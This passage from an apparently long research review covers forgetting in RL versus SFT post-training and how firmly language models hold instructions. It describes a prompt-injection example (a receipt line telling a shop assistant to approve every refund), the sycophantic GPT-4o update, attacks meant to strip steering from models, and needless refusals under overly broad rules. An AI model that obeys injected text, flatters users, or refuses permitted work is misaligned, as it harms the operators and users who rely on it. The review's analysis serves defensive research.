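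On-policy training tends to find a nearby solution because the model can learn only from replies it already gives. Let $p$ be the current policy and $S$ the set of correct replies to a prompt. If training keeps the correct replies and discards the rest, the model learns from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid S)$, which has the same proportions among correct replies as before. For any policy $q$ that always answers correctly,

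$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$. The model therefore learns from replies drawn from the nearest perfect policy. SFT on outside replies doesn't favour nearby policies, since those replies can come from any distribution.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the perfect policy nearest the original model. The ideal policy $\pi_\star$ of the penalised objective approaches the same policy as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, so in theory RL without a penalty gives the same result as RL with a very weak one. The proof requires a reward of 0 or 1 and a family of policies with a simple geometry, which neural networks generally lack. The proof also puts the new policy first in the KL divergence, whereas the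 forgetting law puts the old one first. In experiments, on-policy training kept the model closer to the original whether or not it used incorrect replies as negative examples.

The compliant policy closest to the starting model is not always the best one. In the earlier example of a difficult constraint, the model gave an ordinary reply with a probability of 0.9, an empty but compliant reply with 0.08 and a good compliant reply with 0.02. The closest policy that always complies is 2.30 nats away and gives the empty reply 80% of the time. A policy that always gives the good compliant reply is 3.91 nats away. If both compliant replies earn the same reward, staying close to the starting model favours the empty one.

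### A weaker correlation

Chen and colleagues, who also found that RL forgets less, checked the law on their own models. They estimated KL from 100 test examples for each model, and its correlation with the loss on other tasks was 0.52. A straight line therefore accounts for only 27% (0.52²) of the variation in that loss.

The table shows their results. The first number is the loss on other tasks in percentage points, and the second is the KL divergence.

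| Model and trained task | SFT on the model's own initial replies | SFT on a larger model's replies | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
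| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from combining different tasks. RL on Countdown moved Llama by 70.6 with no loss, while SFT on MMLU moved it by 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. Calculated for each task from the values in the table, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Tasks with long replies also tend to have larger KL values. Shenfeld and colleagues' figure of 0.96 comes from a single task and a single network, so this problem can't affect it.

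Other differences in design may contribute. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, which can follow the data more closely than a straight line. They had many checkpoints at intermediate distances, whereas Chen and colleagues had three finished models for each combination of model and task. The two studies also measured forgetting on different sets of tasks, since Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets.

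The higher correlations within each task still call for some caution, because there are only six models per task and the two trained with RL always have both a small distance and a small loss. Distance predicted forgetting poorly among the SFT models, and in four of the six rows the SFT model that had moved further forgot less. KL can therefore distinguish gentle from severe training on the same task, but these results give little reason to use it to choose between two similar SFT runs or to set one budget for all tasks.

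### Measuring distance on the wrong prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on the new task is the wrong measure because forgetting happens on old tasks. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses the old tasks instead. If the reward on an old task varies by at most $B$ and replies have at most $H$ tokens, the average reward on that task changes by at most

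$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average KL per token on the old task's prompts, measured along the old model's replies. For a reward between 0 and 1 and replies of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.001 the limit is 32 points, and at 0.01 it is 100, which guarantees nothing.

A very small KL divergence on the old prompts rules out serious forgetting, but a large one may be harmless, as when a model rephrases correct answers. KL divergence on the new prompts gives no such guarantee, and Luo, Wang and colleagues consider it a useful substitute only when the old and new tasks are similar.

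*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason why distance on the new task might mislead. Like Chen and colleagues' toy model, it represents the old and new behaviours as two hills of probability. If the hills are far apart and the target includes the old behaviour, reverse-KL training can move the new hill substantially while barely disturbing the old one. With SFT, mixing in a share of old data preserves the old behaviour in the same proportion.

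Luo, Wang and colleagues tested their argument by training image-and-text models on five recent tasks, one after another. The tasks included medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
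| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| CPO, the researchers' own method | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

Models trained with RL forgot less than those trained with SFT, but still forgot a lot. Luo, Wang and colleagues report that across three model sizes, the KL penalty reduced learning without consistently improving final accuracy. It did help the 4B model, where it reduced forgetting by 4.36 points and learning by only 0.67.

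They also say *RL's Razor* credits RL's advantage partly to the KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. A penalty that fails to reduce forgetting is therefore weak evidence against the law, because penalising a distance is different from measuring it. The penalty may be too weak to change the distance much, or training may keep the penalty low without protecting old skills.

Results for SFT are also mixed. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from news-style or biomedical documents. Adding a KL penalty to SFT left roughly the same losses in instruction following, mathematics and programming, although such a penalty removed most of the forgetting in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. Their method, DiSC, makes KL the main objective. A frozen copy of the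 model predicts a sentence after reading the text before it, and the model in training learns to match these predictions without that text. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT on one set of documents lowered scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and over 25 in mathematics, while DiSC lowered each by less than 5.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the more an ability had improved between the pretrained model and the finished one, the more of it SFT destroyed, with a correlation of about 0.9. Instruction following, mathematics and programming suffered most, while general knowledge barely changed. They see this as strong evidence that SFT pushes a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. The result also shows a limit of any single distance, which might predict how much a model forgets in total but not which abilities it will lose.

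### Equal movement in the weights, unequal damage

Distance in the weights is a worse predictor than distance in the outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared several measures on the toy task.

| Measure | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL on the new task, old model first | 0.96 |
| KL on the new task, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
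| Size of the change in weights, three versions | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in activations, two versions | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The direction of the KL divergence made little difference here, but the choice between outputs and weights made a large one. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in weights and $F$ is the Fisher matrix of sensitivities. Suppose a model has two weights with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.5 nats, and moving the second by the same amount produces 0.00005. The distance in weights is identical, but the change in output differs by a factor of 10,000.

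Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law also relies on a few sensitive directions. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much unrelated behaviour changes under a simple squared-error objective. The bound depends on how much the weight directions used in the new training overlap with those that affect other behaviour, so a small update can have wide effects.

Sensitivity does not seem to explain forgetting fully. When Shenfeld and colleagues weighted the change in weights by the Fisher matrix, using sensitivities measured on the old task, the result predicted forgetting with an R² of only 0.58. One likely reason is that the Fisher approximation holds only for small changes, and fine-tuning often makes larger ones.

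*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (ICML 2026) argues directly against using weight distance to predict drift. Models whose weights had moved about equally far during training on a narrow task differed in how much general ability they kept. The paper calls this the "drift paradox", but it is a paradox only if weight distance should predict forgetting, so it doesn't contradict a law based on KL divergence. CPO's results fit the same pattern. CPO penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and models trained with it lost little performance. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen weights gave almost the same final accuracy as GSPO.

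### When runs share one curve

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also reports that, under fixed training conditions, runs tend to follow the same curve relating task learning to loss of general ability. Many techniques meant to stabilise training change only how fast a model moves along this curve. A run that uses one may appear to forget less, but only because it has learned less, and stopping the ordinary run earlier would have given the same result.

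This is a good reason to compare methods at equal performance on the new task. Lin and colleagues preserved far more general ability with a smaller learning rate, but their model also learned slightly less. Testing whether it had left the curve would require a checkpoint of the faster run at the same task accuracy. In a similar comparison, Anchored Learning matched low-learning-rate SFT on school mathematics and kept slightly more general ability, so it seems to have left the curve, though not by much.

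According to the ICML paper, a model can leave the curve only if its updates turn towards directions where the loss curves less sharply. Turning this way improved general ability at the same training performance. A controller that measures only the size of the updates could easily fail to detect the turn.

Shared curves also make correlations between distance and forgetting harder to interpret. Distance, training time and forgetting all tend to grow during a run, so distance and training time will each predict forgetting even if neither causes it. A convincing test needs runs that fall off the usual curve. The toy task included such runs. SFT on the nearest solution gave a better balance of accuracy and forgetting, as its smaller KL divergence predicted. The language-model results contain no equally clear case.

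### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep the distance fixed and vary everything else:

1. Take one large model and several new tasks, including instruction following. For each task, train copies with SFT on outside replies, SFT on regenerated replies of the model's own, and RL with both narrow and broad rewards.
2. Save checkpoints often, then select those with the same KL per token on the new task and similar accuracy on it.
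3. Measure KL on a broad set of other prompts as well, to compare the two kinds of output distance.
4. Test old behaviour as well as old abilities, including refusals, tone, length and the quality of whole replies, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

If distance alone predicts drift, checkpoints with the same KL from the starting model should lose about the same amount, whatever the method or data. If their losses differ by more than the variation between seeds, something else matters. The third step would then help to show whether researchers had measured KL on the wrong prompts.

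Testing behaviour is necessary because benchmark scores and KL divergence can both miss harmful changes. Scale matters because *RL's Razor* tested language models with at most 14 billion parameters and leaves open whether the law holds for the largest models. Frontier developers could run this experiment most easily, since they have the compute and already save checkpoints during training.

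## Does closer instruction following make behaviour less steady?

The answer depends on whose instructions the model follows more closely. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the system prompt allows refunds within 30 days. A customer insists that the limit is 60 days, then attaches a receipt to which somebody has added a line telling the assistant to approve every refund. The model could respond to three different things:

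- Holding to a standing instruction means applying the 30-day rule throughout the conversation.
- Yielding to the latest message means changing the answer because the customer has just objected.
- Obeying text without authority means treating the line in the receipt as a command.

The shop wants the model to follow the rule and ignore the line in the receipt. The model should yield if the customer points out that it misread a date, but not if the customer merely repeats the claim. All three count as responsiveness, so a single score can hide changes in opposite directions.

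A simple formula shows why more responsiveness can make a model either steadier or less steady. Let $a$ be the weight that a model gives to a standing instruction, $b$ the weight it gives to a conflicting message, and $g$ its general readiness to follow instructions. Suppose that it holds to the standing instruction with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(a-b)}}$$

| Difference a − b | P at g = 1 | P at g = 2 |
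|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Training that only raises $g$ strengthens the model's existing tendency to follow one source over the other. To make the model reliably steadier, training must change the difference between $a$ and $b$, which requires examples where the two sources disagree. Yoon and colleagues put the request and its constraints in the same user input, so their experiments don't show which source their models would follow when the two conflict.

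### Attention to a standing instruction

Li and colleagues found that chatbots gradually stop following their system prompts. They also compared LLaMA2-7B before and after RLHF, and found that the model gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention after RLHF. They concluded that RLHF reduces drift within a conversation but can't eliminate it.

The comparison is weak evidence that training makes models steadier, because it measured attention rather than instruction following and covered only one pair of models from 2023. LLaMA2-chat-70B was also trained with RLHF, and it still drifted.

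That model also gradually adopted the instructions given to the simulated user, although it saw only that user's messages and not the instructions themselves. It was probably imitating the other speaker rather than obeying a command, so teaching a model which commands to ignore might not prevent this.

Training on other tasks can also weaken a model's hold on standing instructions, as it did in the Laguna models.

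### Beliefs under pressure

A model can also yield on matters of fact. If it says that Oslo is in Norway and a user objects without giving evidence, it may back down. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) develops a way to estimate which beliefs are fragile.

They use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true, false or neither. The "neither" statements concern invented things, such as cities that don't exist. If the probe's most likely answer is "true", the statement counts as one of the model's beliefs. The measurement then has four steps:

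1. Find the threshold $t$, the lowest probability of truth among the model's beliefs.
2. Pair each belief $P$ with every other statement $x$ that the model does not reject.
3. Give the model the sentence "Given $x$, $P$" and use another probe to estimate the probability that it is true.
4. Calculate the share of these statements for which the probability stays above $t$.

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

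If a belief stays above the threshold for 880 of 1,000 statements, its stability $\gamma$ is 0.88. The models' average scores had a median of 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs.

Dies and colleagues compared 12 instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions in all three domains, using only statements that both versions treated as true. The tuned version had higher average stability in 28 of the 36 comparisons but was less stable in some of the others.

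Part of the difference could come from the threshold, which depends on each model's least certain belief. Suppose a belief has a probability of 0.9 given 700 of the statements, 0.5 given 200 and 0.3 given 100. With a threshold of 0.6, its stability is 0.7. If the model's least certain belief becomes less certain and lowers the threshold to 0.4, the first belief's stability rises to 0.9, even though its probabilities haven't changed.

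The scores also predict behaviour only loosely. Dies and colleagues asked the tuned models to judge statements as true or false, challenged each answer three times, and measured how much the probability of the original answer moved. They compared pairs of beliefs that the probe had rated almost equally probable. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain, but the median difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge, depending on the domain. The 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. The differences were closer to zero in the pretrained models, perhaps because they had no training in conversation.

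The 77.8% figure therefore describes an internal measure, not how often tuned models keep their answers when users disagree. Keeping an answer is also not always good. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that survives all counterevidence would be very stable, and they advise against using their score as a training target. A better target would reward a model for changing its answer when the user gives good evidence and keeping it when the user merely insists.

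### An update that made a model too agreeable

The best-known case of a model becoming too ready to yield to users is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

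OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

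A small change in the weights on the reward signals can reverse which reply training favours. For example, an honest reply might score 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 in user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 35% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

With a weak KL penalty, even the narrow lead in the last row matters. At $\beta = 0.01$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the honest one by $\exp(0.02/0.01)$, or about 7.4. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not give the real weights.

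The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the few users who tried it before release seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward, because such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both the reward and the trial.

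The case is only limited evidence that instruction following makes models unsteady. It rests on OpenAI's early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, and the new signal rewarded approval, not compliance with instructions. Before restoring the older version, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt. The model apparently still responded to standing instructions while it yielded too easily to users, which suggests that instruction following and steadiness can vary separately.

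Chen, Arditi and colleagues made models more sycophantic by training them on data chosen to produce unwanted traits. This is controlled evidence that fine-tuning can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't show that ordinary instruction training does. To test that, a researcher could train copies of one model on the same prompts, rewarding some copies for compliance and others for user approval, then check whether they abandon correct answers when challenged without evidence.

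### When a steady default resists a legitimate instruction

A model can also be too steady. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) measured how far a system prompt could move 11 models from their usual positions. They used 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as freedom of movement. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

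Each model answered without a system prompt, then with one that made it a staunch defender of individual rights, and then with one that made it a staunch defender of government authority. The steerability score is the highest of the three averages minus the lowest, so it can't exceed 4. In English, the mean score across models was 3.10, which means a typical model moved most of the way from one end of the scale to the other.

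Gemma 3 27B's score changed the most. It averaged 2.27 without a system prompt, the second-lowest of any model, but almost 5 when given the role of a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4's score changed the least, and it averaged only 2.4 in the same role. A model's default score did not appear to predict how much its score would change, so testing only the default gives little evidence of how firmly the model holds that position.

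Samway and colleagues describe Claude's result as resistance to manipulation, which is fair if someone is trying to turn a public information service into an advocate for repression. But a teacher might use the same prompt to prepare a class for a debate, and would find Claude unhelpful. Gemma did better at holding to a standing instruction. A floor on the Assistant Axis can create the same conflict between resisting manipulation and following instructions.

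Claude was also easier to steer in Romanian and Chinese than in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its English safety training may not transfer fully to other languages. If so, a value that looks firm may partly be a habit tied to the language of training. The study can't establish this, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not apply to current ones.

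### Teaching a model to rank its instructions

Developers can reduce such conflicts by deciding in advance which source takes priority. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) describe the usual order in *Prompt Governance?*. The company that provides the model sets basic rules, the developer of an application adds its own within those limits, and users can make requests that neither set of rules forbids. OpenAI calls this a "chain of command". Text that a model only reads for information, such as a web page or the shop's receipt, should have no authority.

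Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to respect such a ranking. In the formula above, this training changes the difference $a - b$ instead of $g$. The training needs examples of conflict, in which the right reply follows the higher-ranked source, and examples in which a user's request fits the rules and the model should comply. If every example contained a conflict, the model could learn to ignore or refuse users whenever a rule was present.

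Even a model that ranks its instructions perfectly may refuse needlessly if a rule is too broad. In an example from Neumann and colleagues, a developer uses the system prompt to tell a model to avoid content about real public figures, and a user asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. The system prompt ranks above the user's request, so the model should refuse. But the developer may have been worried about fake quotations or defamation, and refusing to write an ordinary homework essay would not help prevent either.

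Dong and colleagues' specialist assistants had a related problem, since amplifying their system prompts also made them refuse relevant questions more often. A test of ranked instructions should therefore report both how often a model resists improper commands and how often it refuses harmless requests.

Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about how well system prompts control a model. Some papers report that stating priorities helps models resolve conflicts. Others find that models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than user-defined values, or that they break explicit safety rules. Neumann and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on the text of system prompts may get a false sense of control.

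A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark which text came from the developer and which from a web page, but the model has to learn to act on them. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a document the model will read, which is called prompt injection.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that separate instructions from other text more sharply. StruQ (2025) combines a structured input format with instruction tuning. ASIDE (2026) applies an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation, to the vectors that represent tokens, so the same word has different vectors in instructions and in data. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) gives a pretrained model an extra route to the system prompt and leaves its original weights unchanged.

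### Conditional pretraining

Castillo and colleagues build in the separation from the start of pretraining. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a decoder that writes text and an encoder that reads a list of features describing the next stretch of text. The decoder can use the encoder's output, but the text can't change that output.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. Castillo and colleagues applied one to a Gemma model and combined thousands of patterns into 844 features. They then divided the pretraining documents into segments and labelled each segment with some features that were present and some that were absent. Because the labels came from the text the model was about to predict, the model learned to rely on them. They also spliced documents together, which made the preceding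 text less useful for predicting what came next.

They explain the advantage with a simplified case in which the training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source $f$ from the text so far:

$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_f p(\text{token} \mid \text{text}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{text})$$

Suppose a formal word has a probability of 0.3 in Wikipedia text and 0.01 in Reddit text. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the source being Wikipedia and 10% to Reddit, the word has a probability of 0.271. If a few chatty sentences lower the probability of Wikipedia to 10%, the word's probability drops to 0.039. When a separate input sets $f$ to Wikipedia, the chatty sentences can no longer change the probability of each source, but they can still affect the word's probability in other ways.

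To test this, Castillo and colleagues steered models to express 50 different concepts. An attacker then added text to the user's request to try to remove the concept from the reply. A judge scored how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. In one attack, a language model tried up to eight additions for each concept. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, which had the concept in their prompts, kept 26% and 19% of their original scores. Mancelle-3B kept 92% when the concept was defined by example texts and 88% when it was defined by a one-sentence description.

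However, ordinary fine-tuning also helped a great deal. Castillo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size, on conversations that expressed a concept given in the prompt. The table also includes two stronger attacks. In one, a second model learned to write the added text through reinforcement learning. In the other, an optimiser used the steered model's gradients to choose four vectors to add in place of words. These vectors were either unrestricted or limited to mixtures of real tokens.

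| Model and steering | Score kept, up to eight additions | Concepts removed by the trained attacker | Score kept, optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81–91% |
| Mancelle-3B, description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81–92% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow a concept named in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned to follow a list of features in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

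Against the weakest attack, the fine-tuned model with the concept in its prompt did nearly as well as Mancelle-3B. The separate channel made a large difference only against stronger attacks. Its protection also depends on the attacker having no access to the model's internals. When an attacker could add vectors directly to the activations, Mancelle-3B's steering weakened about as much as other methods did.

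The comparison with Qwen and SmolLM3 needs particular care, because these models were trained on over 10 trillion tokens and Mancelle-3B on only 500 billion, mostly repeats of a 54-billion-token set. Mancelle-3B is also far less capable than Qwen, scoring 35.0 on MMLU compared with 57.0, while the fine-tuned Pythia scored 38.6. A smaller experiment controls for the difference in training by comparing a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle with an ordinary model of almost the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks, the version with the separate channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

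### Where to train responsiveness

Castillo and colleagues conclude that developers should build in control early, but their experiments don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of design. Mancelle-3B differs from an ordinary model both in having a protected channel and in having used it since the start of pretraining. To find out which matters more, a researcher could add the same channel to a finished model and repeat the attacks. If adding it late worked as well, developers could save a lot of compute, because labelling enough text for a single pass through the data would take about half as much compute as the pretraining itself.

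A protected channel seems best suited to standing instructions, because nobody can change them by writing in the conversation. It is less clear how it would handle detailed rules. In the tests, models only had to express a concept, and 844 features probably couldn't describe a 30-day refund limit with exceptions for faulty goods. A model would still need fine-tuning to apply such rules and to judge when a user's objection deserves a different answer.

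The attacks also don't test whether Mancelle-3B can tell a hostile addition from an ordinary change of mind. If a developer steered the model to write humorously and a user with bad news asked it to stop, it might resist that request as it resisted the attackers. The developer would have to decide which settings users may change and give them a way to do so outside the text.
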